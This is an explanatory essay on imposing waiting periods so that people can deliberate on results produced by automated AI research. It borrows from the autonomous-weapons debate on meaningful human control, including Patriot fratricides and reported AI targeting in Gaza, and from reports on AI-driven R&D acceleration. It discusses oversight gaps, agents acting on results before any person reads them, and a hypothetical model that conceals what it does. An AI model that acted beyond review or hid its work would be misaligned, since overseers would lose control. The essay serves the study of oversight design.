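# Imposed waiting periods for human deliberation on automated AI research

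## The time condition and automated AI research

An imposed waiting period, or hold, is a set time during which an AI laboratory may not use a result its own AI systems have produced, or may show it only to reviewers, so that people can think about the result before anyone builds on it. The proposal responds to the speed of AI systems, which now do a good deal of the work of developing their successors and produce code and experiments faster than the people around them can read them. The reasoning behind a hold comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which diplomats, lawyers and roboticists have discussed for more than a decade how much control a person must keep over a machine that can kill.

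Many of them call the answer meaningful human control, meaning that people must exercise real, not just nominal, control over what the machine does. Roff derived the standard from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper she wrote with Richard Moyes of the London organisation Article 36 for a meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that somebody who presses a fire button because a computer has indicated a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. The second premise makes the standard demanding, because it rules out arrangements that look like control only on an organisation chart.

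Roff and Moyes deliberately left the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" open, to signal that states still had to work out what it meant. They list four things that make control possible: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with a capacity to intervene; and accountability. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do, and where machines act too fast for people, another system could intervene. They also wanted the user to act while the information was still current, which limits how long a person may take but does not yet guarantee a minimum time to think.

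### Sharkey's levels and conditions

The demand for time to think comes from Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short guide for the states in the Geneva talks, adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
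|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | The program offers a list of targets and a person picks from it | Possibly acceptable, if the person demonstrably deliberates |
| 3 | The program picks the target and a person has to approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
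| 5 | The program picks the target and attacks on its own | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 on psychological grounds, even though it requires a person to look at the target and approve it before anything happens, which many people would call keeping a human in charge. He divides human reasoning into fast automatic processes, like those used to ride a bicycle, and slow deliberative ones, like those a diplomat needs for a hard decision (the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" and "System 2"). Deliberation in this sense is attentive reasoning that looks for missing evidence and alternatives, and that could end in a refusal. It uses up attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and a person has to make an effort to override it.

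Sharkey lists four features of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous when an operator is looking at a targeting screen. It suppresses doubt, so an ambiguous object looks like a target. It leads the operator to infer causes and intentions that aren't there, so people loading muckrakes onto a truck appear to be loading rifles. An operator reasoning this way also tends to believe information just received and to pick out whatever confirms it. Finally, the operator relies only on the evidence present and doesn't consider what might be missing. In Sharkey's example, an operator may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter when a quick look around would show the wolf that is after his goats.

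The habit of believing is the root of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and not look for evidence against it. Sharkey thinks level 3 invites this bias. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. One experiment is thin support for a flat "unacceptable", though Sharkey was writing a guide for delegates, not a literature review. But his objection matters a great deal for waiting periods because it doesn't mention time pressure, and the definition of level 3 doesn't limit how long the operator may take.

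Level 4 adds a time limit and reverses what happens if nobody acts, so the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Sharkey objects to both changes. He argues that a short veto window leaves no time for doubt and brings out all four bad habits at once, and gives the example of the Patriot missile system that shot down allied aircraft during the Iraq war. The reversal, he says, deprives civilians of the presumptions that protect them under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The length of the window and the default on expiry (what happens if it closes with no decision) are therefore separate design choices.

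From all this Sharkey drew five necessary conditions. A commander or operator should:

1. know the full situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have sufficient time to deliberate on what the targets are, on whether attacking them is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely incidental and accidental effects;
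5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

The fourth condition, the time condition, requires in general terms that a person have enough time to deliberate before the machine's proposal takes effect. Sharkey doesn't specify a number of minutes; what is "sufficient" depends on the questions the person has to work through. He also doesn't treat time as enough by itself. If it were, the third condition, which requires active participation, would be redundant, since anyone with enough time would already be participating actively.

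### What states have agreed

Governments have taken up a good deal of the vocabulary of human control. The time condition has fared worse. The talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, and a Group of Governmental Experts has done the drafting. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating text of 18 December 2025, contains formulations on which the group had provisionally found consensus. Its phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it attaches five measures to it. States should:

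- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that they can deactivate it in a timely manner, or build in a mechanism by which it disables itself;
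- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This list refers to time twice, in a limit on how long the machine may run and in timely deactivation, which is close to Sharkey's fifth condition. Neither gives anyone time to think. Under a later part of the text, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", and other provisions cover training and understandable interfaces. So the delegates had accepted part of Sharkey's analysis of the problem but had not included his solution.

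They also disagreed about the phrase's legal force. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, wrote that the chair had moved it from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Türkiye later took the contrary view, saying in its statement on the final report that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as demanding constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

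The July 2026 draft of that final report still had a paragraph on human judgement and control with four specific measures. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep that detail. It also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, but it did not ask them to add time to deliberate. Shortly before adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) defended the same paragraph, naming the chain of command and the restrictions on scale, time and space among the elements to keep. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, warned in August that the talks had come to focus so much on legal compliance that meaningful human control risked "being downplayed".

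Nearly 130 countries agreed to the report on 5 September (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it "heavily watered-down". The report is unlikely to require time to deliberate, since other governments were weakening it and neither the December text nor the Red Cross's list of additions included such a requirement.

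The treaty's review conference then had to decide what to do with it. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November 2026. By Løvold's account, at around two in the morning on the last night, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to produce a text, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and states put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Anyone who applies the time condition to AI research is therefore borrowing a scholar's proposal, since there is no settled international rule.

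### What automated AI research is

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do much of the work of proposing, coding, running and interpreting experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into generating and selecting research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which feeds the next round of ideas. Design includes writing and debugging code and assembling data, while running a large experiment involves spreading it over many machines and watching for signs of failure. The paper counts any use of AI to carry out part of this process as automation, from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do everything. Automation is therefore a matter of degree, and its extent within a laboratory can vary widely from stage to stage.

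Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI systems do more of the research, people may shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. This is a form of supervisory control, which Sharkey's levels grade. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, describes engineers who already direct and review code instead of typing it. An engineer who must approve a finished change is working at about level 3 on Sharkey's scale.

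Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could narrow the gap, because it frees researchers from routine work and leaves detailed logs that make a machine's work easier to audit than a colleague's. It could also widen the gap, because automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour that need review, while people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the close knowledge that lets them spot errors. Chan and colleagues also mention that oversight could fail when time pressure leads to carelessness, a concern Sharkey raises about weapons targeting.

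### How far it has gone

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection extends far beyond a short run of data, but a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in half a year makes it hard to dismiss.

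The share of work led by AI doesn't show whether the work as a whole goes any faster. The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes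 models from all developers. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, a judgement it described as substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but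 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

People still do substantive work in AI research. According to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR understood that AI could not yet do work of great significance entirely on its own in the most important steps of training Anthropic's models. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. If progress runs twice as fast, a one-week waiting period covers as much progress as a two-week period did before.

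METR's other measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete alone half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 27-hour task would take a skilled person more than three working days, so a reviewer has several days' worth of decisions to check and did not see any of them being made.

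The same update included tasks where no program can check the answer, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The cause is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well when a computer can confirm success at once and poorly when success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new direction for research. These are also the decisions that a laboratory would most want a person to stop and think about.

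A soldier under fire cannot delay the attack while he deliberates, but a laboratory can leave a finished experiment for a month without changing the result. However, Sharkey rejected level 3 even though it sets no time limit, so waiting alone may not be enough for a laboratory to meet a condition written for weapons.

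## What makes a decision time-critical

A decision is time-critical when waiting long enough to deliberate would cost more than people can expect the deliberation to save. Three quantities settle whether it is:

- c, the cost of delay, is the value lost for each day that people wait;
- L is the loss if they approve something they should have refused;
- r(t) is the amount by which t days of deliberation reduce the probability of that mistake.

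Waiting t days is worthwhile if r(t)·L is greater than c·t, where r(t) is how much the wait reduces the probability of a wrong decision, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the loss from each day of delay. If a competent reviewer needs d days to work through the question, the decision is time-critical when c·d is greater than r(d)·L.

Deliberation can't remove more error than there was to begin with, so the error reduction r(t) levels off while the harm from waiting keeps growing. Unless delay is harmless, every hold therefore has a length beyond which it does more harm than good. A hold also reduces error only if people use it to deliberate. If nobody reviews the decision, r(t) stays at zero and the hold only causes delay.

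This example uses invented numbers to compare a decision that is not time-critical with one that is. An AI system proposes a change to how a laboratory trains its next model. One in ten such proposals is bad, and a bad change would waste $50 million of computing. Deliberation can catch eight in ten of the bad proposals, most of them in the first few days. Let r(t) = 0.08(1 − e^(−t/2)) be the probability that a proposal is bad and is caught within t days. If the training run is still weeks away, each day of delay costs $200,000 in postponed work. If the machines are already idle until a decision is made, each day costs $2.5 million.

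| Days of deliberation | Expected saving | Cost if the run is weeks away | Cost if machines stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6m | $0.2m | $2.5m |
| 2 | $2.5m | $0.4m | $5m |
| 5 | $3.7m | $1m | $12.5m |
| 10 | $4.0m | $2m | $25m |
| 20 | $4.0m | $4m | $50m |

When the run is weeks away, waiting is worth its cost for almost twenty days, though the laboratory gains most by stopping after four or five. When the machines are idle, even an hour's wait loses money, because deliberation saves at most $2 million a day and the delay costs more than that from the start. The proposal and the reviewers are the same in both cases, so a manager could have removed the urgency by giving the machines other work.

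### Events, rivals and volume

A constant cost per day is a simplification, and the way the cost really behaves depends on where the deadline comes from.

An event deadline comes from something that will happen whatever anyone decides. Deliberating about an incoming missile does almost no harm until the missile lands, and then any decision comes too late. If the missile will land before a person could finish deliberating, the decision is time-critical, and no rule can change that.

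A rival deadline arises when a competitor could get ahead during the waiting period. For example, a laboratory may fear that a competitor will release a better model first. Each day of waiting adds to the laboratory's disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage depends on what the competitor does, and it would shrink if the competitor waited too.

A volume deadline arises when reviewers have more cases than they have time to review. Delaying any single case does little harm, but each hour spent on one case is taken from the others. An organisation can relieve this pressure on its own by hiring more reviewers or accepting fewer cases.

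### Weapons with and without an event deadline

The crews of the Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, worked under an event deadline when they destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For one of these, a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The proposal describes the operator as nominally in control but really a "witness". In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, adds that the crews trusted the system's automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them.

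But the crew faced a deadline only if the machine's classification was right, and that was what they had to check. A real missile would have arrived within seconds, whereas they could have left a friendly aircraft alone indefinitely. This doesn't prove they should have waited, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. However, when a deadline depends on a machine's proposal being correct, the deadline is as doubtful as the proposal.

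Most military targeting isn't like this. Armed forces distinguish dynamic targeting, against something that has just appeared or may soon be gone, from deliberate targeting, which they plan in advance. A former military lawyer named Cox, commenting on an article about Gaza, quoted a 2012 American instruction on estimating harm to civilians that makes a similar distinction. For a "fleeting target", an observer or aircrew may make a quick field estimate, which the instruction calls "a degraded mode" that increases risk. Otherwise, certified analysts in an operations centre make a formal estimate. American doctrine thus accepted worse judgement in exchange for speed, but only when an event required a quick decision.

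People can face pressure to decide faster even when no event makes the decision urgent. Deliberate military targeting is an example. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) divides it into six phases: commanders set objectives, staff develop and rank targets, analysts compare ways of striking them, commanders assign forces, the forces carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US military has for decades planned its daily programme of air sorties on a 72-hour timeline. Three days gives planners time to look for missing evidence. CSET sees AI as an opportunity to revisit that timeline, and thinks the process could run faster with fewer people while keeping quality and human judgement.

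### Lavender

The most disputed case of hurried approval comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said that Lavender, an AI program, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. They also said the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the program had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was a man. According to the officers, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that this figure came from a random sample.

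Bombing a suspect at home raises at least two factual questions: who is in the building, and whether the suspect belongs to an armed group. Who is in the building changes by the hour. The officers said another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people so that the army could strike once they had entered the family home, but a suspect who has come home may leave again. Membership in an armed group seldom changes overnight, so an analyst could settle that question days or weeks before any strike. The reported 20-second check of membership was therefore too short, since it could have taken longer without delaying a strike.

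The risk in delaying an attack on someone on the list was the harm that person might do in the meantime. According to Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, the officers said they spent only seconds on each check because the list was so long and most of the people on it mattered so little. But a suspect's low importance is a reason to take longer, because leaving him alone for another week risks little, while attacking the wrong man at home can kill him and his family, however minor the intended target.

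The length of the list made the task difficult but not impossible. At half an hour for each of 37,000 names, it would take 18,500 hours of work. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could finish it in under three weeks.

The army was under pressure to produce targets faster than that. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" He was told that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. An intelligence officer in Ynet's report recalled that "they were always pressuring us, to provide more targets".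 Abraham found the same attitude in a 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book presented people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

Neustein (2026), in *Global demand for Israel to finish the Gaza war*, instead blames an impatient outside world. She argues that it imposed an "artificial clock" on Israel while Hamas held more than 240 hostages, and that automation was a mechanical necessity for a small country without the time the United States had in Afghanistan. If she is right, the campaign as a whole had a deadline, but the time available for each name also depended on how many names somebody decided to pursue. A shorter list would have left more time for every person on it, so the pressure on the officers still came from the number of names.

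In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

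The military repeated much of this on 1 October 2026 in reply to *NAZA*, a documentary that draws on 24 anonymous insiders, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). According to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026), the military said AI had never independently selected targets. It said authorised intelligence officers identified them, other professionals planned the strikes and operational commanders made the decisions. It also said the people in the film usually described only "limited, initial stages" of a much broader process.

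That last point has some merit, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know how long somebody else spends on it afterwards. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe a "target room" where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the machine's recommendations and sometimes send them back. But the 2024 statement describes what directives and procedures require, and gives no figure for how long analysts actually took. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, observes in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Elliott thinks both accounts can be largely true, because the military describes the tools as designed and the officers describe how colleagues used them after the attack of 7 October.

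Commenting on Elliott's article, Cox objected that it based an accusation of grave crimes on unnamed sources whose reliability outsiders could not test. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but concedes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The 20 seconds should therefore be treated as one officer's description of his or her own practice, not as a measured average.

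The overall pace is easier to establish, because the Israeli air force announced figures for it. Elliott calculates from them that the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses, generously, that ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would allow about seventeen minutes of one lawyer's time per target. He doubts that such a small group could keep up careful review. Cox replied that commanders know the law well enough to make many of these judgements themselves, and that not every file needs a lawyer.

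They also disagreed about urgency. Elliott argued that the air force should have treated the vast majority of those targets as deliberate. Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so rockets were the main threat to its forces, and he found it hard to believe that every site was an active launcher. Rocket fire sets an event deadline for striking launchers, but not for striking a junior member of Hamas asleep at home.

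If the officers' account is right, deliberation disappeared even though no event forced a quick decision. Most names could have waited, but a rule delaying every strike by a week would have left the 20-second check unchanged. Lengthening it would have required fewer names or more analysts. Dorsey describes the same mechanism in general terms, writing that AI can generate such long target lists so quickly that staff skip the steps meant to verify them. A laboratory can put its reviewers in the same position if it values output and regards their checking as the bottleneck.

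### A minimum time to decide

ARI proposes a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify what counts as judgement, and ARI argues that an operator who merely scans a recommendation and approves it can satisfy the policy. The wait would be the default for non-time-critical decisions to attack people or platforms, such as ships and aircraft. The rule would exempt systems that intercept projectiles already in flight, and commanders could waive it for operational need.

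ARI takes its figure of five seconds from research in other settings. Studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car suggest that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and that their understanding keeps improving after that, but more slowly after about seven seconds. In research on combat identification, position updates that were about ten seconds late made it significantly harder to tell friend from foe. Five seconds lies between the three-second minimum and the ten-second delay.

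These studies measure how fast people notice things, but Sharkey's time condition requires much more. A driver needs to see the lorry ahead, while an operator who deliberates has to ask what evidence is missing and whether the attack is necessary. Nothing in the driving studies suggests that seven seconds is nearly enough for that. The ten-second limit comes from information about moving forces, which becomes outdated much faster than a file on a suspect. The reported 20 seconds per name in Gaza would have been four times the proposed five-second minimum. ARI stresses that commanders could require more than this minimum where there are many civilians or the harm is hard to reverse. It also admits that the delay alone would not have solved the problem in the Tornado case.

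One objection is that even a five-second delay could be too slow in combat. ARI concedes that a compulsory pause will put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, and Talbert writes that "in peer conflict, slow can be dead". ARI answers that American forces already operate with delays from slow computers and poor communications, and that Aegis, the navy's air-defence system, leaves its supervisors time to intervene.

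The objection concerns a deadline set by a rival, and its strength depends on what the rival could do with the extra time. Five seconds may decide who survives when two ships are exchanging fire, but nobody would notice them in a 72-hour planning cycle. Tempo also matters in deliberate targeting, since a side that takes three days to plan what its enemy plans in three hours could lose a war, but a difference of many hours is not a reason to refuse an operator five seconds. Talbert himself wants missile defence to run at machine speed and strategic strikes to keep their slow parts. He would also protect judgement in other ways, for instance by requiring whoever authorises a strike to give a one-sentence reason for it.

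### Research results

Research results vary in urgency as much as targets do. A mathematical proof has no deadline set by an outside event, because it will still be true next month. Its discoverer may fear that somebody else will publish first, but a dated, sealed copy can establish who had it first while others check the argument. The delay then only keeps people from using the theorem, and they can usually do little with it in the first few weeks.

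A software flaw that criminals are already exploiting is the opposite case, because they can attack more victims each day it goes undisclosed. The flaw is time-critical in the full sense, but not every decision about it is. Disconnecting an exposed system is urgent and easy to reverse, while the permanent repair can be reviewed more carefully once the system is safe. If an AI system reports the attack, someone should quickly confirm that it is happening, for the same reason that the Patriot crews needed to doubt what their screen showed. A flaw that nobody is exploiting yet leaves more time, and finders usually give the software's maker a set period to fix it before they publish.

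When engineers discover a fault during a training run, the urgent decision is whether to pause, because thousands of expensive chips may be training a model that will be useless. Laboratories save copies of a model as training proceeds, so engineers can pause to think and then resume from an earlier copy. During the pause, the cost of delay is that of idle machines, which may be enormous or, if the laboratory has other work for them, quite small. As in the worked example, the laboratory partly determines how urgent the repair is.

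The hardest case is a safety result that people need before the next model comes out, such as evidence that the model conceals what it is doing. The company chooses the release date, often in response to competitors rather than to an outside event. If the company will release on that date regardless, holding the safety result could do harm by letting the model go out with a known defect. If the release can wait as well, the hold only delays the launch. A hold that covers safety findings but not the models they concern would therefore be worse than no hold.

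New training methods, model designs and ideas for experiments can also lose value quickly if a competitor develops them first. Competitors gain much of what a company loses by waiting, so the overall loss is smaller than the company's. There is still some overall loss, because the public waits longer for any benefits of the research.

Events therefore do not make proofs or findings about how models work time-critical. The same is true of proposals for training methods or designs if no machine is sitting idle waiting for them, and of safety findings if the release can wait too. The main exceptions are flaws that attackers are exploiting, the decision to pause a faulty run, and warnings about a model already in use. A laboratory would have to exempt these from any general hold or give them a much shorter one.

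## The argument for holding research results

A laboratory that wants its people to have time to think could stop everyone from using a new result for a while. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A result changes nothing until someone or something acts on it.
2. Most results lose little value while they wait.
3. The laboratory controls when anyone may use them.
4. People will use the wait to deliberate.

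If all four premises are true, the laboratory can meet the time condition by working out how long a competent person needs to think a result through and holding the result for at least that long. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that reviewers can have enough time. Premise 4 is about how reviewers behave, and Sharkey's rejection of level 3, which has no time limit, is a reason to doubt it.

### Agents that act at once

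A new training method does nothing until somebody trains a model with it, so people have a chance to think before they use it. A gun crew facing an incoming missile doesn't have that chance, because the missile will do its damage whether or not anyone has thought about it.

In an automated laboratory, though, that chance may last only seconds. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, finishes an experiment and writes the outcome to a shared log. Another agent reads the log and starts the next experiment before any person has opened the file. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect signs that laboratories are heading this way. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model has produced. They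 also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describing a stage of adoption at which the AI starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception". Cherny put Anthropic one step short of that stage.

This doesn't refute premise 1, because the agent that starts the next experiment is acting on the result. But it affects how a laboratory has to enforce the hold. A memo asking staff to wait a week won't slow the agents, so the laboratory has to block their access to the result, which requires knowing which files each agent can open. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the permissions they give their AI systems, and count this among the easiest ways to start measuring oversight. Blocking agents also disrupts more work than delaying a publication, because it interrupts chains of experiments in which each experiment depends on the previous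 result.

### Results that lose value while they wait

Premise 2 is that most results can wait with little loss, which is true of proofs, findings about how models work, and training methods when no machines sit idle waiting for them. One objection is that the premise considers only how many results can wait, and not how much harm it would do to delay the rest. Suppose 99 in 100 of a laboratory's results would lose almost nothing if held for a month, but the hundredth is the repair for a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people already use. The premise would be true of that laboratory, but holding every result for a month would still be a disaster.

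A laboratory could exempt urgent results from the waiting period, but someone would then have to judge whether each result is urgent on the day it arrives, before anyone has deliberated. The laboratory can limit the damage from wrong judgements by exempting only steps that it can easily reverse, such as taking a faulty model offline.

A result can also lose value suddenly because someone else finds it. If outsiders rediscover a result at an average rate of λ per day, the probability that nobody has found it after t days is e^(−λt). With one rediscovery a year on average, a result has a 78 per cent chance of staying secret for 90 days. With one a month, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the hold would have to be cut to about a week to restore the 78 per cent chance. These rates are invented, but in general, if rediscovery becomes twelve times as fast, a hold has to be twelve times shorter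 to carry the same risk.

The harm from rediscovery during a hold depends on the result. If criminals rediscover a software flaw, the software's users suffer, which is a strong reason to keep holds on flaws short. If a rival rediscovers a training method, the laboratory loses its competitive lead, but its reviewers still need just as long to judge whether the method is safe to use.

### What a laboratory can control

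A laboratory controls its computers, shared code and training runs, so nobody can put a new method into its next model without access to them. It has much less control over what people know. A researcher who has read that a method works can't unlearn it. The knowledge will influence which experiments the researcher tries next, and the researcher may take it to another employer. The laboratory can't avoid this by withholding the result from everyone, because reviewers have to read it.

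Agents are easier to control in this respect. If an agent has read a result too early, engineers can delete its session and notes and start a new copy that has never seen the result. This no longer works once a model has been trained on the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain it, and that the company may not be able to detect them at all.

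Premise 3 is therefore safest when the hold restricts uses of a result but lets a few people know the result. A leak then does less harm than it seems to, because even if the method appears on a public forum, the laboratory can still decline to train a model with it until the reviewers have finished.

### What a hold has to specify

A laboratory can hold the same result in several ways, and each leaves something open.

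| What the laboratory holds | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Outsiders using the result | Staff and agents use it freely inside the company |
| Merging code | Anyone adding it to the software that all teams share | Engineers copy it into their own projects |
| Use in training | Anyone building a model with it | Ideas from it influence other experiments |
| Access by other agents | Agents reading it and building on it | Someone who has read it describes it to an agent |

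Holding back publication is the most familiar option but the least useful here. Bodkin and colleagues note that laboratories use their newest models internally before they release them, and that recent serious incidents involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only at public release miss the risks of automated research. Keeping results out of training is probably most important, because engineers can reverse a change to shared code in an afternoon but can't easily undo a model that took months to train.

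That difference also affects how long the waiting period should be. A single period for everything is simple to enforce, but a laboratory that can hold results for only a limited total number of days should use most of them for steps it can't undo. It also has to list its exemptions in advance, mainly for emergencies in which delay does harm.

The laboratory must then decide who may lift the hold early. If the team that produced the result can lift it, the team can end the hold whenever it becomes impatient. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may be capable of oversight and still forgo it because of cost or negligence. Bodkin and colleagues would give the decision to independent auditors, who select important pieces of work and question the people responsible, who must answer without using AI. If nobody on the team can explain the work well enough, development and any release that depends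 on it stop until someone can. The auditors would review only a sample of the work, so they would not examine most results, but any pause they imposed would have no end date.

### When the hold runs out

Suppose a laboratory holds every result for a week, and the week ends without a decision. If the rule is that the result then goes into use, the reviewers' silence counts as consent. This is the limited veto of level 4 on Sharkey's scale. A week is far longer than a Patriot crew had, but the definition of level 4 doesn't depend on the length of the window.

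Under the alternative rule, which is Sharkey's level 3, the result stays locked until somebody approves it. Sharkey rejects level 3 too, so this rule doesn't satisfy him without some assurance that the approver really thinks about the decision. It does remove his additional objection to level 4, that the action goes ahead unless a person intervenes.

The two defaults differ most when reviewers fall behind. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results in a week and its reviewers get through 40. If results go into use when the waiting period expires, 60 are used unread, without anyone breaking a rule or necessarily noticing. If results stay locked until a reviewer approves them, 60 pile up, and managers hear about it immediately from the teams that can't continue. The backlog will put pressure on reviewers to approve results carelessly, but the laboratory will at least know that it has too few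 reviewers.

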